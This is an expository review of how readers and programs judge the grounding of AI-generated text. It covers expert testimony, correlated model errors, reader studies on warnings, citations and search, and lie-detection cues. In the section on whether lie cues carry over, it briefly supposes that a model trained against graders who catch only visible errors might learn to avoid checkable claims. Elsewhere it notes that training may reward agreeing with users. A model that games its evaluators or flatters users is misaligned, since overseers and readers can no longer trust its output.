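# Judging whether AI text is grounded when only part of it can be checked

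## What grounding means, and why some claims cannot be checked

Grounding is the relation between a claim and a source, or a body of evidence, that supports it. The term is used mostly in connection with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large collections of text and generate new text on request. A biography or medical answer from one of these models may contain dozens of separate claims. A reader can look some of them up quickly, but others rest on a letter that nobody has digitized, or on a result that only a specialist could follow. The reader still has to decide whether to accept the whole text. Much of the thinking about that decision is older than language models, because laypeople have always had to decide which doctor or expert witness to believe.

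### Grounding and truth

The survey *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a response grounded if every claim in it can be traced to a document in a knowledge base the user has specified. It defines factuality as agreement with common knowledge of the world. If a hospital's chatbot answers only from the hospital's approved articles, its answers are therefore grounded even if the articles are wrong.

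A claim can be true without being grounded. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper on expert testimony, gives an example. A man sits in his parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone nearby call out the make and color of each passing car. He has some reason to believe what he hears, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. If the speaker now says "red Volvo" and a red Volvo does go by, the claim is true, but nothing available to the speaker supports it.

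The opposite case is a claim that faithfully repeats a false source. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The claim would have passed a check against the cited page. Researchers have also built such cases on purpose. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) gave models texts implying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then asked where it is. The answer "Rome" shows that a model used the text. If the text had placed the tower in Paris, the model could have taken the right answer from the text, its memory, or both, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence of grounding.

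In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and compared the statements in its AI Overviews with the pages they cited. After correcting for the errors of their automatic classifier, they estimated that the cited page supported about 57% of the cited statements. They also had a model score each overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of .01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest, 40.4% against 39.2%. Google's system may answer largely from what the model learned in training, or it may attach citations after writing the answer; the study could not determine which. Omissions also help explain the result, because they accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost and cannot be found by comparing a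 statement with its source.

Lawyers use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of AI legal research tools, called an answer grounded only if it made valid references to relevant legal documents, and "misgrounded" if it misread a source or cited one that did not apply. A faithful summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction would not count as grounded under this definition, though a computer scientist would say it was. The computer scientist's definition requires less, but it separates whether the source supports the claim from whether the source should be believed, which have to be checked in different ways.

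### Supported, refuted, undecided

A claim is supported if the evidence backs it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and undecided if the evidence does neither.

A source can support a claim without using the same words. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a paper on what AI assistants should retain about their users, accepts a claim if the source states it outright or if roughly two independent signals point to it. One weak hint or plausibility alone is not enough. Excluding plausibility matters here because nearly everything a language model writes is plausible.

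Many verifiers, the programs or models that compare claims with evidence, return only two verdicts. *RankJudge* (2026) has its fact-checking model mark each claim as grounded or not, so a contradiction of the reference document gets the same mark as a harmless extra detail. That is enough to tell whether a writer stuck to the document, but not which of the unsupported claims are false. Agnoli and colleagues were more careful. They recorded a statement as indeterminate when the readable citations gave no support and another cited page would not load, which happened for 2,618 of 24,060 statements.

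A true claim may leave no evidence that a search would find, so an empty search counts against a claim only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a search would find evidence for 5% of true claims of its kind and for no false ones. An empty search then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 49%. If the claim is about who won a national election, a search would find evidence at least 99% of the time if it were true, so an empty search lowers the probability from 50% to about 1% or less. Claims about obscure subjects are more like the first case, and a reader who judges them false whenever a search finds nothing will reject many true ones.

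### Five ways to be uncheckable

A claim is verifiable if it is specific and factual enough that evidence could in principle show it to be true or false. It is checkable if a particular evaluator can settle it with the sources, time and skill they have. All other claims are uncheckable for that evaluator, for widely varying reasons. The following passage and the man in it are invented.

> Teodor Halvik (1871–1938) kept the light on the island of Skarn from 1899 to 1925. He was the finest keeper the coast ever had, and the town ought to name a street after him. On foggy nights his ghost still trims the lamp. He had considerable influence in the district. In 1902 he wrote to his sister that he meant to emigrate. On the morning of 4 March 1911 he drank his coffee standing up. His notebooks, now in the national library, contain a sound proof of a theorem about continued fractions.

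The years of service are checkable if the lighthouse authority kept a staff register and the reader can get at it.

Calling Halvik the finest keeper expresses an opinion, the part about the street is advice, and the part about the ghost is fiction. None of these is true or false in the ordinary sense. *FactAppeal* (2025), a collection of labeled news sentences, makes a similar distinction. It counts a sentence as factual if it mainly makes a statement about the external world that can be objectively true or false, which excludes feelings, judgments, calls to action and questions. Sentences of these kinds can still misrepresent a source. One overview in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and none of the cited pages gave that instruction. The instruction is neither true nor false, but whether a cited page gives it is a matter of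 fact.

"Considerable influence in the district" is too vague to check. It leaves out whom Halvik influenced and how much influence counts as considerable, so almost any record of his life would fit it. The writer could fix this by saying that Halvik sat on the parish council for ten years.

Halvik's letter to his sister may be in somebody's attic, or it may have burned. The claim about it is verifiable, since a descendant who had the letter could settle it at once, but the reader can't check it. The claim about the coffee is also true or false, because Halvik either stood or sat that morning, but unless someone wrote it down, nobody can find out which. The reader can still ask how the writer could have known, as with the blindfolded speaker. Shao makes a related distinction between subjects where reliable human knowledge is lacking and subjects where it exists but the model can't access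 it.

Anyone with a library card can read the notebooks, but most people would learn nothing about the proof from them. Goldman distinguishes two forms of this difficulty. A reader may not understand the statement at all, usually because they don't know the technical vocabulary, or may understand it fully but be unable to tell whether it is true.

Checking programs try to do part of this sorting automatically. The sorting also helps a human reader decide what to do next. A vague claim needs to be rewritten, a private source requires a request for access, and the claim about continued fractions needs a mathematician to check it. Without a mathematician, the reader can only judge how reliable whoever made the claim is.

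### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Goldman's paper examines that last resort. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman asks whether a novice who hears two experts disagree, and who lacks the time or ability to become an expert, can have good reason to trust one over the other. He assumes that the novice has no opinions in the field firm enough to use, so the novice cannot judge the experts as scientists judge one another, by comparing a colleague's statements with what they already believe.

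He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. Late in the paper, he adds that a statement is esoteric only relative to a standpoint. His example is the statement that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. It was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on that day will know.

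Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have. The first is the experts' arguments. The novice cannot judge the premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and is cautious about it, since a well-coached witness can also give quick, polished answers.

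The second is the agreement of other experts, and here he does some mathematics. Let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing a hypothesis H. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = (P(X | H) / P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H))

The last factor is the second expert's contribution. Suppose each expert believes true hypotheses of this kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. One expert's belief multiplies the odds on H by 4, and two who judge independently multiply them by 16. But if Y is a disciple of X who believes whatever X believes, the last factor is 1 and the total stays at 4, however many such disciples there are. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided he is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is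 right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Appraisal by third parties comes next, including degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the candidate shares their methods and basic beliefs. Interests and biases come fourth. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for.

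He thinks the fifth kind, track record, may be the novice's best source, and the eclipse example shows why. If someone's statements are esoteric when made but repeatedly prove right once anyone can check them, the novice can conclude that this person has some special way of knowing. Luck is a poor explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works. Verified experts can then vouch for others or train them, so the novice can justifiably trust those people too.

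### Whether the criteria themselves take expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a novice cannot use these criteria well without already being an expert. Industry advocates often debate better than honest scientists. Agreement counts only among people who are suitably independent, yet scientists constantly rely on one another, and the acceptable amount of reliance varies by field in ways only insiders know. Each side accuses the other of bias, and both sides include professors. Even a track record can mislead. If new brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. A novice who rules on such matters does something close to what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, where an expert passes judgment outside his own field.

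Levy thinks people reasonably use the criteria all the time, but only to extend trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to its authors. A person who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can apply every criterion conscientiously and still be misled. He proposes changing people's surroundings so that the visible signs of reliability match actual reliability more closely, much as trade associations once made it safer to buy from strangers.

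In *Experts*, a handbook chapter that shares Goldman's main title, Grundmann concedes much of this. He gives skill in debate no substantial weight, and he notes that track records help only where experts make predictions that laypeople can follow, which excludes history, mathematics and philosophy. Agreement among experts is a good sign of truth, but a layperson must already know who the experts are to rely on it, which is circular. His solution starts with science as an institution. Laypeople may presume that it selects competent members through training, open competition and criticism, and then rely on the consensus among those members. They should drop the presumption when they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

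Levy could fairly answer that this is one more extension of trust, from an institution to its members. That is true, but this trust comes with a statement of what should end it, which the person who trusts badly in Levy's account lacks. Goldman also claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. He admitted that novices will only occasionally have track records to go on, and called his own conclusion decidedly mixed. Levy's main examples are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which one side has money and works to fake the signs of expertise. Nobody does that over the dates when a lighthouse keeper served. The criteria are probably more reliable for ordinary questions than Levy allows, though they get weaker wherever someone stands to gain by faking those signs.

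### What an AI system can offer as evidence

A person reading an AI-written report usually has one source, with no rival to point out its mistakes. Whether that source could count as an expert depends on the definition. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts accounts that require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons with accounts that require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) treats expertise as requiring personal accomplishment and recognition by others, and holds that AI systems take part in neither. A reader deciding whether to accept a report can leave that dispute open and ask which of Goldman's five kinds of evidence are available.

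A model can supply an unlimited number of arguments. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible story made to fit an answer it had already chosen. A premise that the reader can check is still valuable in that case, but Goldman's indirect inference from performance to knowledge becomes less reliable. Goldman distrusted quickness and smoothness even in people, and a reader can learn almost nothing about a model from them.

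Agreement is where AI systems differ most from a panel of human experts. Three chatbots do not give three independent opinions, because all of them have learned from much the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures somewhat overstate the effect of shared training, since a real surprise makes all competent forecasters wrong in the same direction, whatever they have read. Tests on questions with fixed answers are stronger evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, even though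 at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Using better models does not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more their mistakes coincide.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

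p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%, and the worst case is 5%. Pairing models from different families helped little in one set of experiments, which read verdicts from the models' internal activations. It lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the activations showed no improvement. A second model's agreement is therefore some evidence that a claim is true, but much weaker evidence than a second independent expert's agreement. Agreement among web pages may also be becoming weaker evidence because, as Marchal and colleagues note, AI agents can produce material that looks like several independent sources.

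Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, already provide third-party appraisal. Marchal and colleagues propose adding expert-supervised examinations, with agreed thresholds for each field. They also propose cryptographic credentials that would establish who built an AI agent and what it has permission to do. A medical license establishes more than that, and a person who holds a credential also risks penalties for dishonesty and the loss of a career.

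A novice can ask who paid for a drug study, but there is no equally simple question to ask about a language model's interests. A model has no consulting fees to disclose. Its developer does have commercial interests, though, and training rewards whatever the developer chose to measure, which may include agreeing with the user.

Track records are the most promising of the five, because a model answers enormous numbers of questions and people can score many of the answers later. How far a good score carries over to the unscored answers is a statistical question. But *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize that a particular question lies beyond it. Following the philosopher Edward Craig, the paper says an informant should be competent and should also give some detectable sign by which the inquirer can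 judge whether to rely on it. A good doctor does this by saying that she is not sure and sending the patient to someone else. The invented passage about Halvik gives no such sign, and its sentence about the coffee is worded as confidently as its sentence about the years of service.

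## How readers without expertise judge a text they cannot check

A reader who cannot look up any of the claims about Teodor Halvik will still form an opinion of the passage. It is smoothly written and internally consistent, and it gives exact dates but no sources. Except for the ghost, it fits what most people believe about lighthouse keepers. Psychologists call such features cues when people use them to judge something they cannot observe directly, such as the passage's accuracy.

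Goldman's reasoning about agreement among experts also applies to cues. A cue is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that it occurs more often in accurate texts than in inaccurate ones. If 90% of true answers and 90% of false answers are fluent, fluency does not change the odds that an answer is true, however strongly readers respond to it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on people who take advice from AI systems, notes that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Developers can change this to some extent. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues that the review describes, people systematically misjudged what a model could answer correctly, but less so when the wording of the answers matched the model's internal confidence. Confident wording can therefore become a useful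 cue, but readers can't tell from the text whether the developer has made it one.

### Slightly false and grossly false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether ordinary readers notice false answers. They took 54 general questions from a standard benchmark and had GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, write three answers to each. One was genuine, one contained a subtle fabrication and one contained an obvious fabrication. In one set, "white" in the genuine answer became "pale violet hue" in the subtle fabrication and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the obvious one. Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

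On average, readers rated genuine answers highest (3.99), then slightly false ones (3.21), then grossly false ones (2.43). They did much worse at identifying individual answers. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as correct for a genuine answer and 1 or 2 as correct for a false one, so random guessing would succeed 40% of the time. Readers correctly identified 72% of the genuine answers and 53% of the grossly false ones, but only 29% of the slightly false ones.

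When asked why they had judged answers to be false, 71% of participants mentioned claims that could not be verified, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. The most common reason, unverifiable claims, is doubtful because there are many true claims that a given reader cannot check.

The false answers in this experiment may also have been easier to spot than real errors. The researchers told the model to write them, and this affected the wording in ways that an ordinary mistake may not have. The slightly false answer about the color added the word "surprisingly", and the grossly false one called the matter a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

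### Warnings

Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The notice lowered the average rating of slightly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of grossly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30, but genuine answers stayed at about 4.0, so it did not make people doubt everything equally. Readers caught 32% of slightly false answers with the notice, compared with 25% without it. The notice had no measurable effect on how often people chose to "like" or share false answers.

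Later studies are less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

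Participants in the 2024 experiment had to react to answers and rate their accuracy, so a reminder that answers may be false was directly useful. Someone who wants a diagnosis or a refund is thinking about something other than rating accuracy. A general warning also applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the reader decide which one to doubt. Cabrera and colleagues had better results describing where a particular system tends to fail, which helped people find its errors in three kinds of task.

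### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The most informative experiment on cues is by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they wrote 32 yes-or-no and either-or questions from children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. One asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (The correct answer is no, since the share is about 48%.)

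Each of 308 participants then answered eight of the questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves. The last column of the table shows their average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

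| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Random guessing would have scored 50%. In the row for bare answers, readers had only their prior beliefs to go on, and they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Kim and colleagues had selected the questions to be hard in this way, so the result does not mean that prior belief is generally misleading. On everyday subjects most of what people believe is presumably true, and a claim that contradicts it deserves suspicion. But people often consult an AI system because the subject is unfamiliar, and on unfamiliar subjects plausibility is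 a weaker guide to whether an answer is true.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right and wrong answers received almost the same average rating, 5.52 and 5.51 respectively.

Contradictions were a better guide. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 explanations of right answers did. The one about Brazil claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory wrong answers 69.7% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83.3% of the time. The contradictions were unplanned, and with only three of them, the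 difference may partly reflect the questions in which they occurred. Seeing that 213 is about half of 430 takes no special knowledge, yet participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers almost as often as with wrong answers that had no explanation (73%).

### Citations that few people open

Sources were the only addition in the experiment that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had found that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them would probably find the correct answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than people who had sources and didn't open them (24.2%) or people who had no sources (19.5%). Some of that difference may be due to other differences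 between people who open links and people who don't.

Sources also made people more confident, whether or not the answer was correct. For wrong answers without an explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) examines how citations affect readers' trust, including when they are unrelated to the answer. The researchers invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For part of the group, the citations were random links from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a numeral, and readers saw the web address only when they hovered over it. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. People checked the citations in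 only 9.8% of the answers that had any.

The paper's summary also claims that trust rose even when the citations were random. Others have repeated this, but the evidence for it is weak. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, leaving about 0.13. The one direct comparison between random citations and none covered only answers whose citations people had checked. Average trust was 7.55 with random citations and 7.73 without any, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

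It is odd that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations, because readers who did not use the mouse saw the same numeral whether or not the citation was random. People checked roughly one answer in ten, so trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points to explain the whole gap, and it fell by nowhere near that much. Some of the gap is probably chance variation between the groups of people, which the analysis understates by treating each person's ten ratings as independent. The safer conclusion is that citations somewhat increase trust among people who mostly do not look at them.

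Ding and colleagues did not test whether answers with citations were more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues scored answers for accuracy in their audit of Google's AI Overviews, and found that those with citations were no more accurate than those without. An unopened citation is therefore poor evidence that an answer is accurate. A citation lets the reader check the answer, but its value depends on someone doing so.

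People who check a chatbot's answer may check only whether it is grounded in its sources. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, in *Who says that's true?*, followed 30 people as they used Google and a chatbot to settle everyday questions about science, health and food. With the chatbot, many stopped comparing independent sources and looked instead at whether it had correctly represented the pages it had picked. A familiar website name was often enough to satisfy them. They did not check whether those pages were right or whether better sources disagreed, and almost nobody asked the chatbot why it had chosen them.

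### Search results beside the answer

If people rarely open links, a designer can show them the evidence directly. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiment with newer models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) and 560 new participants, who each rated nine answers. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for the question. A third had to run the search themselves, with a query already typed in, and upload a picture of what they found. The table gives the average accuracy ratings, again from 1 to 5.

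| Condition | Genuine | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated genuine answers 0.32 points above slightly false ones. The gap grew to 0.62 points when readers were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Both conditions made readers doubt false answers more, by about the same amount, but only searching for themselves made them trust genuine answers more. Nahar and colleagues ruled out better search results as the cause, since about 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer. They suggest that people may be suspicious when a system supplies evidence for its own answers. The effort of searching may also make people read the results more carefully.

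These improvements are real, but the middle column shows that the average reader still placed slightly false answers above the midpoint of the scale, even with a correct answer on the screen nine times out of ten. Readers whose questionnaire answers showed a taste for hard thinking did better only with the grossly false answers, although they were more confident in all their ratings.

False answers also seem to have become more believable between the two experiments. Readers who saw neither a warning nor search results rated slightly false answers 3.29 in the first experiment and 3.66 in the second, and grossly false answers 2.56 and 3.01. Genuine answers scored 3.98 both times. Better writing by newer models is one possible explanation, but the instructions to the models had also changed.

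Searching online helps readers judge a text only if it returns accurate information. In five experiments on news articles by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Search results for a false story can be full of pages that repeat it, and results on an obscure subject may contain nothing relevant.

Developers also have a reason not to offer this kind of help. Participants who saw search results rated the AI system lower overall, about 3.3 instead of 3.55, because they had learned that some of its answers were wrong.

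### Who decides to check

Outside an experiment, readers choose whether to search, so it matters what prompts them to. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but the wrong answer named elephants, which were the subject of a later, more famous study.

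If people checked when an answer looked suspicious, most would have checked some answers and not others. Instead, 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. What predicted checking best was how far a person trusted chatbots in general, and those who trusted them most were the least likely to look elsewhere. They were more likely to put further questions to the same chatbot. Many participants said afterwards that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the record of what they did. (Some people may have escaped the record by using another browser window.)

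People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them only when the answer was wrong. Feeling familiar with the topic made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Both impressions changed how much people agreed with the chatbot overall, without making them much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

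Opening more websites did not make people more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools did score higher, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way of checking. In their data, the people who used such tools most were more accurate than others, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where he or she used them more than usual. The higher scores may therefore reflect differences between the people rather than a benefit from using the tools, especially as different models tend to make the same mistakes.

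Tone also mattered. Half the participants got a chatbot that gave the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the friendly tone roughly doubled the odds of a person agreeing with it. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance, so friendliness probably makes people more likely to agree in general, not only with errors. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided.

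*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who had come across false output, 58% said they recognized it by its poor quality. But people can only describe the errors they noticed, so the figure leaves out any well-written false answers they missed. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Discovering errors doesn't necessarily make people more careful. About half of the chatbot users in the survey said that experience with false output had left their trust unchanged. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who had just looked at a random citation trusted the next answers as much as before.

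### Details that liars avoid

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for much longer, because police officers and judges often must assess statements they cannot check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of this work. Body language has turned out to be nearly useless for detecting lies, and people who try to spot them do barely better than chance. What people say has been a somewhat more promising cue than how they behave.

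The verifiability approach is the idea that bears most directly on uncheckable claims. It assumes liars know that a detailed story is more convincing than a vague one, but also that an investigator may look into any detail, so they give details that nobody can check. For example, a suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus at the time of a burglary gives the police something to investigate, while one who says she was alone in her kitchen does not. The approach therefore predicts that liars will offer fewer checkable details than truth-tellers and more uncheckable ones.

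Researchers test this by telling some participants to give a true statement and others a false one, then counting the checkable and uncheckable details. In a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, as predicted, and the effect was moderate in size. Contrary to the prediction, liars did not give more uncheckable details. This result counts against the reasoning of readers who told Nahar and colleagues that unverifiable claims had made them suspicious. Even when people lie on purpose, a large number of uncheckable details is not a sign of lying, though a shortage of checkable details may be.

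A moderate effect conventionally means that the averages of the two groups differ by about half a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and half of the statements are lies, the best possible cut-off classifies this share of statements correctly:

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

Here d is the difference between liars and truth-tellers, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.5, the accuracy is about 60%. Catching 95% of the liars would mean also accusing about 87% of the truth-tellers. Brennen and Magnussen also point out that most of the studies were too small, that the approach's inventors co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet tested it in the field.

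*Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reports that true accounts contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones. The difference across 40 studies was 0.55 standard deviations, and using it to sort statements would classify about 61% correctly.

Vrij and colleagues class the verifiability approach as an interview method that actively tries to bring out differences between liars and truth-tellers. An interviewer can ask for details that the police could check. A truthful witness can usually think of a receipt or a person who was there, while a liar has to refuse or risk being caught.

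### Lies inside true accounts

According to Vrij and colleagues, liars more often embed lies in a largely true account than invent a whole story. For example, a liar might describe a real bus journey but change the day it happened. The liar then has little to invent and can include real sights, places and times.

In two experiments, liars gave fewer details than truth-tellers even about the true parts of their accounts. In one, everybody carried out the same mission and then described what they had done. The liars had been told to lie only about the reason for the mission, which the interviewer never asked about, so they could describe everything truthfully. In the other, liars had to leave out one part of the mission, and they gave fewer details about the remaining parts too. The liars had enough material but said they had kept their stories simple, and those who did so most gave the fewest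 details.

A single lie can affect a person's whole account, because the speaker is being careful throughout. But these differences are between group averages, so they are little help in judging whether a particular statement contains a lie.

### Whether these cues carry over to AI text

The verifiability approach relies on liars avoiding checkable details for fear that somebody will check. A language model that produces a false sentence in the ordinary course of writing need not have that fear. It may give an exact date or page number that anyone could look up and find to be wrong, and lawyers have been sanctioned for filing court documents with precise citations to cases that did not exist. Asking for checkable details doesn't put a model under pressure as it does a suspect, because the model can easily supply more. The request is still useful, but only because the reader can then check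 the details.

Length and richness of detail are unreliable cues for similar reasons. Liars keep their stories short partly because they must remember what they said, but a model's earlier text remains in its input. There is also no reason to expect one invented sentence to make the true sentences around it more guarded. Suppose a measure of detail averages over sentences, and a wholly invented text differs from a true one by half a standard deviation on that measure. If only a tenth of a text is invented and the rest is unaffected, the difference shrinks to about 0.05 standard deviations. The best cut-off would then classify about 51% of texts correctly.

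However, models learn to write from people, who are generally more specific about what they know, and some of that pattern may survive in a model's output. Training could also have an effect similar to a liar's fear of being caught. If the people or programs that score a model's answers penalize only the errors they can find, the model may learn to make fewer claims that they can check, without anything like an intention to deceive. Its text might then lack checkable details, as a liar's statement does. The lie detection studies cannot show whether this happens.

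The experiments on readers provide little direct evidence about how invented AI passages are worded. Nahar and colleagues used two sets of false answers, both from models told to write falsehoods, so words like "surprisingly" may reflect the instructions more than how models usually go wrong. Kim and colleagues also obtained their wrong explanations by asking for them, but they requested the right ones in the same form, which makes the comparison fairer. Three of the 12 wrong explanations were self-contradictory and none of the right ones were, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

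Contradiction is the cue that carries over best from judging people to judging AI text, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Brennen and Magnussen recommend that investigators compare a statement with the person's earlier statements and with independent facts instead of looking for signs of lying. If two claims cannot both be true, at least one is false, whether a suspect or a language model produced them. Finding no contradiction does not show that a passage is true, because an invented passage can be perfectly consistent. Nine of the 12 wrong explanations were, and readers believed those most.

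## Splitting a text into claims and checking each against a source

An internally consistent passage can still contradict the historical record, and the only way to find out is to compare it with sources. Doing this by hand is slow. In 2023, researchers paid people about $4 to check a single machine-written biography, typically 110 to 155 words long, against Wikipedia. Programs now do much of this work, and most follow the same procedure. They split the text into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and drop any that can't be verified. They then search for evidence, give each claim a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score.

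### FActScore

The $4 biographies come from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who set the pattern for later work. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Whole sentences turned out to be too large a unit to judge, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. If a response y contains the set of atomic facts A, and C is the chosen source, then

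f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / |A|

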